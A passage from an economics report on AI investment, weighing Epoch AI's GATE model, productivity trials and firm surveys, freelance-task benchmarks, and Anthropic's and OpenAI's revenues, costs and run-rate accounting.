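Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it as the first investment model he knew of to separate improvements in chips from improvements in algorithms. His main concern was that ρ is fixed, so the relationship between human and AI labor never changes. An AI system that starts by assisting experienced workers might later supervise or replace them. Golub thought that many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy. The technical paper acknowledges this limitation.

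Benzell and Fradkin object that the model uses one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, so it treats trimming a hedge and driving a bus as complements to the same degree as washing hair and cutting it. Benzell argues that many tasks are easy to substitute and that growth depends on the few that aren't. Potlogea and Ho respond to worries about bottlenecks by arguing that growth usually surges even when bottlenecks are much tighter. That only partly answers Benzell, because lowering ρ makes substitution harder across all tasks equally instead of creating a few tasks that nothing can replace.

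Another gap is that the model lets software replace people at any task, including mining and cleaning, without robots. Benzell supposed that AI could take over about a quarter of all work without new equipment. It would have to take over all of that work for growth to come near 20 percent by 2027. He and Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand, an estimate that hardly changed after they read the paper. Epoch AI concedes that AI will probably need robots and other equipment, and that leaving them out makes some predictions unrealistic.

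Epoch AI's broader defense is that GATE also leaves out things that would speed up growth. AI in the model doesn't invent anything outside computing, so a fully automated economy still uses the same factories and medicines as before. The model also can't produce a rapid cycle of AI systems improving their own software unless the whole economy booms too. Potlogea and Ho add that modelers who keep adding bottlenecks until the results look sensible may just be forcing the answer they expected. The warning is fair, but it doesn't make the default results more likely. Errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, and slow robot construction would matter most in the early years, when the model's predictions are hardest to believe.

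Epoch AI warns that its GATE model probably makes poor predictions close to full automation and afterward. In the model, training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do. Once AI can do all of them, the planner stops training, although real developers might want systems that can do things no human can. Epoch AI also says in the documentation that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

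### Why private investors would commit less

GATE can estimate how much AI would be worth to the world if its assumptions held, but it can't predict what investors will do. It contains no firms, share prices or interest rates. Golub notes that a planner's choices can match those of a market under ideal conditions, but only if inventors are paid for the benefits their research brings to others. Potlogea and Ho write that it is "not entirely clear" to them why actual investment is so far below the planner's.

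Partial value capture and doubt could account for most of the difference. Suppose a project costs $100 billion now and, if it works, produces $2 trillion of benefits in five years. Like GATE's planner in the default run, the planner here is certain of success and counts every benefit. The firm expects to keep 10 percent of the benefits and sees a 20 percent chance of success. Discounting at 5 percent a year gives:

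| Who values the project | Expected benefit in year five | Value today | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, certain of success | $2,000 billion | $1,567 billion | +$1,467 billion |
| Planner, 20% chance of success | $400 billion | $313 billion | +$213 billion |
| Firm keeping 10%, certain of success | $200 billion | $157 billion | +$57 billion |
| Firm keeping 10%, 20% chance of success | $40 billion | $31 billion | −$69 billion |

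The project is still worth funding under either discount alone, but not under both. The doubtful firm would pay at most $31 billion, a fiftieth of what the planner would pay. If it required a 15 percent return, which is more typical of a risky business, it would pay at most $20 billion.

A fiftieth of $25 trillion is $500 billion, which is in the same range as the industry's actual spending. The comparison is rough, because the 10 and 20 percent are invented and investment doesn't shrink in exact proportion to value. Still, it shows that investors could accept GATE's estimate of how valuable AI would be and spend about what they do now.

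Keeping 10 percent of the surplus would be a good result for the firm by historical standards, since Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2 percent. Competition from free models reduces the share further. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares a better model's value to the firm that builds it with its value to society. When a customer switches to the better model from a free open-weight one, the customer gets part of the gain, and none of the gain comes at a rival seller's expense. The direct effect is that firms invest too little, although high profit margins or rivals' reactions could lead them to invest too much.

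Raising the money is a separate problem. The planner can redirect output, but a firm has to persuade people to invest their savings. The technical paper puts the world's gross savings at about 27 percent of output, so the planner's 24 percent would use up nearly all of them and leave little for housing, roads or any other industry. A firm will also find it difficult to borrow against future profits while lenders doubt that those profits will come. If the project fails, lenders can seize the chips, but at GATE's depreciation rate less than a quarter of the hardware would be left after five years.

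Investors also have to consider how governments would respond if the project succeeded, since a company that took over much of the world's paid work would be an obvious target. Potlogea and Ho mention punitive taxes on unusually high returns and regulations that keep AI out of some kinds of work. Such measures would reduce the payoff mainly in the best outcomes, which account for most of a long-shot investment's value.

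Finally, a firm can gain by waiting. Suppose the firm in the example could keep 40 percent of the benefits instead of 10. Even with a 20 percent chance of success, the project would have a net present value of +$25 billion, so building it at once would be profitable. But suppose a $10 billion pilot would reveal within a year whether the project will work. If the firm built only after a successful pilot, it would receive the benefits a year later but avoid wasting $100 billion in four cases out of five. The net present value would rise to about +$90 billion. GATE's planner has no such reason to wait in the default run, because it already knows that automation will succeed. A real firm also has to weigh the risk that a rival will take the market while it waits.

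Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects developers to invest, release a product to see what it earns, and then decide whether to invest more. They could still end up spending a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, and considers this potentially justified if AI can automate significant parts of the economy. But developers who invest in steps don't have to believe in full automation at the start, because their next investment depends more on how much customers will pay for the latest model.

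## Experiments and surveys on what AI is worth to its users

A business shouldn't pay more for an AI tool than the tool adds to its profit. Few studies measure profit, so most of the evidence is about how much work people get done. In a *randomized trial*, researchers randomly choose which workers or tasks get the tool, so a later difference in output probably comes from the tool rather than from the kind of person who likes using it. Surveys reach more firms and cover newer models, but they record people's beliefs about their own productivity, which can be badly wrong.

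### The first trials

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an assistant built on a GPT model. The employer gave it to one team at a time, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by about 15 percent. Novices gained 34 percent, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), and the most experienced agents gained very little.

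In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and let half the participants use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time and produced better texts, and the weaker writers gained most.

*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares two early results on AI programming assistants. In a laboratory experiment, developers with an assistant finished a small, well-defined JavaScript task in 55.8 percent less time. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed company, those with an assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, which works out to 21 percent less time per task, well under half the laboratory effect. Real jobs include meetings, old code and unclear requests, so a seller who priced a tool by its laboratory result would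 overestimate its value to an employer.

### Programmers who were slower than they thought

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the 20 percent saving the developers believed in is far outside that range.

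People who believe a tool makes them faster will pay for it whether or not it does, so early sales can exceed the value delivered. That can last until employers find a way to check whether the tool makes people faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long either group took.

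METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. Others declined to join at all. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Still, developers who turn down $50 an hour to avoid doing half their tasks by hand evidently value the tools highly, even if they can't reliably judge their own speed.

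METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project never needed one. Employers should therefore base what they pay for AI on the added value, not on the speedup that sellers will prefer to advertise.

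Even the value figures may be inflated. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

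### Workplace trials published in 2026

The largest of these trials was again in customer service, but its effects were much smaller. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba with 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave about half of them an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Over four weeks, access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1 percent, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers gave slightly better ratings but came back with the same problem just as often.

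One reason for the small effect is that agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. When access led them to use the assistant, it shortened chats by an estimated 4.1 percent. Another reason is that Alibaba's chats are short and follow standard procedures, while the agents in the earlier study handled long technical problems. The agents with the best previous ratings did worse with the assistant, and more of their customers had to return. Such a tool might therefore be worth a lot to a company that employs mostly beginners but nothing to one with a skilled staff.

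Alibaba ran this experiment in January and February 2024, and the current version of the paper is from November 2026. Customers can now buy models several generations newer than the one Alibaba tested. Nearly all published trials have this lag to some degree, so they are better evidence about which workers gain than about how much today's tools are worth.

A second trial studied whole companies. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, worked with 515 fast-growing startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, every startup got access to leading models, credits to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also got case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The group with the case studies:

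- found 44 percent more uses for AI,
- completed 12 percent more tasks,
- was 18 percent more likely to win paying customers, and
- earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

Both groups had AI, so the last figure measures the value of knowing where to use it rather than of having access to it. The average is also sensitive to a few early successes, because the revenue gains were concentrated in the top tenth of firms and the program lasted only ten weeks. If the result holds up, AI developers can expect a model's sales to keep growing for some time after its release, as customers find uses for it. But developers earn only what customers spend on the extra use, and the customers keep the rest of the gain. The treated startups also wanted 39.5 percent less outside capital than the comparison group, so AI may reduce the demand for investment among the companies that use it, even as it greatly increases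 demand among those that develop it.

Two other studies found gains of a more familiar size. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), people who edited a social media app's design with AI saved 20 percent of their time, although that counts only those who finished. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's work across different weeks. For the same amount of coding time, they completed 40.5 percent more code changes in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks without it. This wasn't a randomized trial, so engineers may have used Copilot more in weeks when the work suited it. The study tested for several explanations of this kind but can't rule them all out.

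### Choices and work that trials leave out

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that trials like these compare AI with no AI. A customer deciding whether to pay for the newest model instead compares it with last year's model or a free one. If any decent model saves 20 percent of a programmer's time and the best one saves 22, its seller can charge extra only for the additional two points. The result in the study's title suggests that this premium could be small. Writing code faster is also worth little if nobody has time to check it, a problem reflected in the title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

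Other omissions make AI look less valuable than it is. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers to describe work they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests code on its own). Only one of the 44 descriptions was of work that would have been done anyway, but more slowly. More than a third involved code or programming languages that the engineers didn't know. A trial that times people on tasks they had already planned doesn't measure the value of such work. The engineers also described the agents' drawbacks, and about half of the 67 who answered mentioned wrong or poor output, some of which had looked right at first.

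### Whether the output is good enough to sell

Another way to measure AI's value is to ask whether a client would accept its work in place of a professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests this on 240 projects from experienced freelancers, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

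When the index launched, the best AI system passed on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Part of the rise came from more generous test conditions. The original computing budget was $30 per project, while the newer systems got $50 or $150 and a second AI that criticized their drafts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

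The budgets allow a rough check on whether this is a business yet. Dividing the budget by the success rate gives the most that a buyer would spend on computing for each acceptable project:

| Model | Projects accepted | Budget per attempt | Budget per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |

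If every attempt used its full budget, a buyer who gave every project to Fable 5 would pay more than the freelancers charged, and would have to inspect six deliveries for each good one. Actual costs would be lower, because most attempts end before using the full budget. At a success rate of about 24 percent, the buyer would pay no more than the average freelancer charged, even if every attempt used its full budget. A sensible buyer would also give AI only the kinds of work it does well, which at the index's launch included sound effects, logos and written reports.

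The cost of checking the AI's work is harder to reduce. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. One architectural rendering looked good only because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude. As long as a person has to open the files to catch such problems, the buyer will deduct the cost of that person's time from what they pay for the AI.

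A high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace the freelancers altogether, because the index excludes work that requires talking with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also note that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. But AI's improvement doesn't seem limited to a few specialties. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks. The more than 60,000 ratings they collected showed gradual progress across most tasks and few sudden jumps. If sales follow ability, revenue is more likely to grow steadily than to surge when AI crosses some threshold.

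### What firms report

Individual workers can save time without their company earning any more. The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, collects data on the whole firm. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used responses from nearly 750 financial executives and found that AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025. The executives expected a gain of 3.0 percent in 2026.

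The executives also reported how AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment. If AI raises a firm's revenue by 1 percent and lets it manage with 0.5 percent fewer people, revenue per worker rises by about 1.5 percent. Calculated this way, the average gains are much smaller, at 0.6 percent for 2025 and 1.8 percent for 2026 (Baslandze et al. 2026, appendix). The economists think this is probably because better work takes a while to bring in money. The executives may also be overestimating their gains, as METR's programmers did. The survey results can't yet separate the two explanations, but revenue data for 2026 and 2027 should make that possible.

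At least half of the firms behind these averages reported no gain in 2025, and over 40 percent hadn't spent anything on AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), another large survey of firms, found that more than 80 percent saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Firms in that survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, less than half of what the American financial executives expected in one year.

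Survey answers also depend on who is asked. People Matters cites a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives, 56 percent of whom had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. It also cites a separate survey of 5,000 office workers, in which 19 percent of executives said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2 percent of non-managers. The executives may really gain more, since much of their work is reading and writing. But they also decide what to buy, so companies may pay for AI based on savings that most of their staff don't see.

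### What consumers gain

Many people use AI for free or for about $20 a month, and none of their benefit appears in a firm's accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated it at $97 billion for 2024.

Sellers couldn't collect most of this benefit simply by raising prices, because it goes mostly to a minority of users. A high price for everyone would drive away the other users, and a low price would charge that minority less than they are willing to pay. Sellers therefore have a reason to offer several subscription tiers, or to show advertising to people who won't pay.

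Professionals name much larger sums. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence, because the question was hypothetical and some people offered more than their entire pay. An employee's offer is also a poor guide to what the employer would pay, since the employer gets most of the benefit of faster work. METR suggests that a better test would be to actually take the tools away from some respondents.

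### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu used early trials to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. His estimate concerns *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. A standard result in economics, Hulten's theorem, implies that if a new technology makes some tasks cheaper, this rises by roughly the share of the economy those tasks account for, multiplied by the saving on them. Acemoglu's estimate for ten years has four factors:

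0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

AI could help with about 20 percent of work, weighted by its value. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that work within the decade. Using it there saves 27 percent of the labor cost, which is the average of the 40 percent in Noy and Zhang's writing trial and the 14 percent in an early version of the customer-support study. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so AI cuts their total cost by about 14 percent.

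Later evidence has changed the first two factors most. The 20 percent came from judgments made in 2023 about what language models could do, before agents could work through a project with many files. The 23 percent came from a study of *computer vision*, in which machines interpret images, and companies often had to build those systems at their own expense. They can now rent a language model by the month, and the price of a given level of performance keeps falling fast. The third factor has changed less. Results from trials since then range from a slowdown to savings of about 20 percent, and only surveys and observational studies suggest much larger savings. There is little reason to change the fourth factor.

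If the first two factors were both twice as high, the gain over ten years would be 2.6 percent. If AI also cut labor costs by 50 percent instead of 27, as it would if METR's respondents were right that it doubles their value, the gain would be 4.9 percent, or about half a percent a year. That would be very good for an ordinary technology but far from transformative.

Using the same method, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, according to a summary by Baslandze and colleagues. The CFO Survey already implies larger gains than Acemoglu predicted, with total factor productivity rising by an average of 0.5 percent in 2025 and an expected 1.5 percent in 2026. But these figures are based on revenue, so they can include gains from using AI to win customers from rivals, which add little or nothing to the economy as a whole.

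Acemoglu's formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do. It leaves out new products and any speedup in research that AI might bring. It therefore gives a reasonable estimate for AI used as an office tool, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a larger transformation is, because it excludes that possibility.

### From productivity to revenue

A productivity gain implies a rough limit on AI sales. American employers pay about $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits. If AI lets them do the same work with 3 percent less labor, it creates about $480 billion in value a year. Sellers of AI can't charge more than that in total, and competition will usually hold them to a fraction of it. If they capture 10 percent of the value, they would earn $48 billion a year, and if they capture 30 percent, they would earn $144 billion.

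| Gain from the CFO Survey | Value of labor saved | Sales at 10% | Sales at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (2025, implied by revenue) | $96 billion | $10 billion | $29 billion |
| 1.8% (2025 as reported, or 2026 implied by revenue) | $288 billion | $29 billion | $86 billion |
| 3.0% (2026, as expected) | $480 billion | $48 billion | $144 billion |

The survey suggests that a typical firm pays roughly a tenth of what it expects to gain from AI. In 2026 the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI and the median large firm $258. With average compensation of around $100,000, a gain of 3 percent is worth $3,000 per employee. A few firms spend far more, which raises the average to about $3,000 per employee, as much as the entire gain. Some of this money goes to staff training, hardware and the firms' own software projects rather than to AI developers.

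Saving time doesn't necessarily save money, either. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, which would lower the national payroll by at most $64 billion. The other $416 billion of value exists only if workers use the freed hours to produce something customers will buy. If they don't, their employers have paid only to make the working day more comfortable, and may eventually question the expense. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues conclude in a revised version of the paper that the typical firm mostly rents its AI, which would make cancelling easy.

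However, the calculation leaves out consumers, foreign customers and new products, which are substantial omissions. Anthropic's worldwide run-rate revenue passed $65 billion in July 2026, already more than the $48 billion that a 10 percent share would give all sellers in the United States. Either AI is worth more to its heaviest users than these averages suggest, or many customers are paying now for gains they expect later.

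The limit also rises if the gains accumulate from year to year. Gains of 3 percent a year for five years would raise productivity by 16 percent, worth about $2.5 trillion a year at today's wages, and sellers would earn roughly $250 billion to $760 billion of that. An investor who expects this can justify far more spending than one who thinks the 2026 gain is a one-time improvement, even if they interpret this year's survey the same way.

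## What AI developers earn

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. At the end of November, OpenAI had annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. Both were losing money on their operations, OpenAI far more than Anthropic.

Anthropic's numbers are better documented than OpenAI's. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic had to file audited accounts for 2025 and unaudited accounts for the first nine months of 2026 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from leaks and from what it tells prospective investors.

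### Revenue so far

Anthropic (2025) said in a funding announcement that its run-rate revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by that August. It was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to later company statements collected by Willison (2026). The table compares the run-rate figures for 2026 with the accounts. Its February figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and its last two come from Ehsan's (2026) *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*.

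| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Revenue of that quarter, times four |
|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $19 billion |
| Early April | Over $30 billion | $46 billion |
| May | Over $47 billion | $46 billion |
| July | Over $65 billion | $68 billion |
| September 30 | About $71 billion | $68 billion |
| October 31 | About $81 billion | Not yet reported |

When sales are rising, a run rate should be below the figure in the last column early in a quarter and above it at the end. Anthropic's figures fit that pattern. February's run rate looks low because sales roughly tripled during the first quarter, so most of the quarter's revenue came in the second half.

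The run rates also show that growth was uneven from month to month, which is not visible in quarterly revenue. Revenue was 47 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second, but much of that increase had already happened by July. The run rate rose by no more than about 9 percent over the next two months, then by 14 percent in October.

OpenAI's growth was uneven too. In October it told prospective investors that its annualized revenue had grown 77 percent in the third quarter and was approaching $50 billion (Wheatley 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), which implies about $28 billion at the end of June. In December it was still about $50 billion, roughly 20 percent below what the company had expected internally, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's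 disappointing debut* (Forlini 2026). That shortfall implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion.

### How run-rate revenue misleads

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, then adding the results. A company with $1 billion of usage fees and $200 million of subscription fees over those periods would report $13 billion plus $2.4 billion, or $15.4 billion. If one customer left a fleet of AI agents running by mistake and was billed $100 million, the run rate would rise by $1.3 billion, even though the customer wouldn't repeat the mistake.

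Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its run rate isn't a forecast, that holidays can move it, and that it can include fees from customers later found to have broken the usage rules. At the end of 2025 the run rate was about $9 billion, almost twice the $4.6 billion the company had booked that year. Anthropic then booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so anyone who had dismissed the $9 billion as inflated would have badly underestimated that year's revenue.

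Run rates reported secondhand are even less reliable. In September 2026, press reports put Anthropic's run rate above $100 billion. That would mean revenue of over $8 billion in September, about half of its revenue for the quarter. Anthropic's later filing reported a run rate of $81 billion for the end of October, so the press figure was far too high.

OpenAI's figure had the same problem in October. The press had reported $68 billion in August, but the company's presentation to investors gave a figure nearly $20 billion lower. According to Wheatley's article, the two differ because the higher figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's, while the lower one was net.

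Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $20. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 in sales and a $20 expense, while one that reports net revenue records $80 in sales. Both make the same profit, but the first reports 25 percent more revenue. Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net, so comparing Anthropic's $81 billion with OpenAI's $50 billion exaggerates the gap between them.

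OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes the method as subscription income plus a yearly projection of usage, based on recent data. The result depends on how OpenAI makes the projection, which outsiders can't check.

### Who pays, and for what

Anthropic describes its revenue as "primarily consumption-based", meaning that most of it depends on how much customers use its models (company filing, quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). More than 40 percent of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to Anthropic's models to their own customers.

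Programming is the best-known use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a revenue run rate of over $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to the company's funding announcement that month. That was less than a fifth of Anthropic's total. But other companies also pay for access to its models to build coding tools, so programming probably accounts for much more of Anthropic's revenue than Claude Code does.

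OpenAI sells a wider range of products, including ChatGPT subscriptions for consumers, access to its models for businesses, advertising, and cybersecurity tools, but it hasn't published a breakdown in dollars. Business sales are growing fastest among the lines with a known growth rate. Their run rate rose 107 percent in the third quarter, compared with 77 percent for the whole company. OpenAI describes its advertising business as "scaling rapidly", which is too vague to show whether it brings in $100 million or $5 billion a year.

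Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent, or about $550 million, of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), an article on the company's draft prospectus. Some investors guess that these were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that let users choose among models from several developers. If they are right, Anthropic's largest customers could have moved their business to other developers more easily than most customers could.

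By September 2026 the customer base was much broader. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the number of customers by what they had spent over the previous year:

- more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier,
- more than 1,900 of those had spent over $1 million, and
- about 250 had spent over $10 million.

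These counts show only that the 250 largest customers paid at least $2.5 billion, less than a tenth of the total. A few of them could have paid billions each.

Anthropic also reports *net revenue retention* of about 900 percent. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago, including those who have since left. As a group, customers who were already paying in September 2025 now pay about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue grew twelvefold, so these customers may account for roughly three-quarters of it.

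Anthropic has grown mostly because existing customers use its models more, but those customers could also cut back. Some organizations have already done so because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

### Where the money goes

A developer's three main costs are computing to serve customers, computing for research and training, and staff. Computing is by far the largest at Anthropic, and the table combines both kinds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year. The table divides that total between the two quarters using the 64 percent rise from the first to the second.

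| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, a tenth of its revenue, including $1.1 billion in shares, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). A program that matches employees' charitable donations with company shares cost another $2.0 billion. That leaves about $3.9 billion for everything else, which probably includes payments to the cloud companies that sell Anthropic's models.

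Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares the company's business to an airline's. An airline pays for its aircraft whether or not it fills the seats, and Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it. That quarter, revenue rose 144 percent while the computing bill rose only 64 percent, so the company was using more of the capacity it had already committed to pay for.

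By the third quarter, Anthropic had run short of computing capacity and bought $5.0 billion of it at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than long-term capacity. Anthropic didn't disclose the difference, but if the short-term capacity cost 13 percent more than the same capacity under a long contract, the extra expense would roughly equal the entire operating loss of $567 million. The donation program cost more than three times as much as the loss. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open. TechCrunch, cited by Dina, considers the weaker margin more likely to be temporary than lasting.

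Other measures of profit give very different results for the same company. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, over three times its revenue. But $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which entitle investors to shares. The value of the shares Anthropic owed rose with its valuation, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

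At the other extreme, Anthropic's *adjusted* operating income for the third quarter was $2.5 billion. The difference from the official loss is about $3.0 billion, close to the sum of the donation program and share-based pay. Leaving out the donations is reasonable if the program was a one-time expense, but leaving out share-based pay is harder to defend because without the shares Anthropic would have to pay its staff more cash.

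OpenAI loses money regardless of such choices. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to leaked audited accounts summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and close to half of its spending went to its supplier Microsoft. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for a single quarter of 2026. Losses at that rate would total $54 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run-rate revenue.

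OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion, which would last almost three years at that pace.

### How a model can make money while its developer doesn't

Part of a developer's loss comes from paying for a model it can't sell yet. Imagine a company that trains one model each year and sells it the next. Each model brings in three times what it cost to train. Serving customers takes 40 percent of revenue, and staff take 10 percent. Each new model costs four times as much to train as the last. All amounts are in billions of dollars:

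| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the current model | 3.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| Serving customers | 1.2 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| Staff | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Training the current model (paid the year before) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| **Profit on the current model** | **+0.5** | **+2.0** | **+8.0** |
| Training the next model (paid this year) | 4.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 |
| **Company's result for the year** | **−2.5** | **−10.0** | **−40.0** |

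The company's annual profit or loss leaves out the cost of training the current model, because the company counted that cost the year before. Every model earns 50 percent more than it cost to train, yet the company's losses quadruple each year. If the company spent $16 billion on the next model in year 3 instead of $64 billion, it would make a profit of $8 billion that year.

But the company only finds out whether a model pays for itself after training it. Suppose a rival releases a better model in year 3 and revenue is $24 billion instead of $48 billion. The current model then loses $4 billion over its life. If the company has already spent $64 billion on the next model, it loses $52 billion in year 3. Its accounts for years 1 and 2 would be the same with or without the rival's release.

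Whether real models pay for themselves also depends on which costs we count. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so a model could look very profitable if we count only its final run and very unprofitable if we count the whole research budget. Failed experiments should be counted, since developers can't seem to build good models without them.

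More seriously, a developer may be unable to cut its spending on training. The company in the example becomes profitable by spending less on its next model, which only works if customers don't leave for a rival that kept spending. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so the company may have to train a new model every few months just to keep its customers. Training is then a running cost like rent, and it makes little sense to exclude it when judging whether the business is profitable.

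Anthropic made an operating profit in its second quarter after paying for both research and serving customers, which is encouraging. OpenAI has not done so, and the case for its business therefore depends much more on future models. Neither company publishes revenue and costs for each model, so outsiders can't directly test whether the models earn back what they cost.

### Cheaper rivals and restless customers

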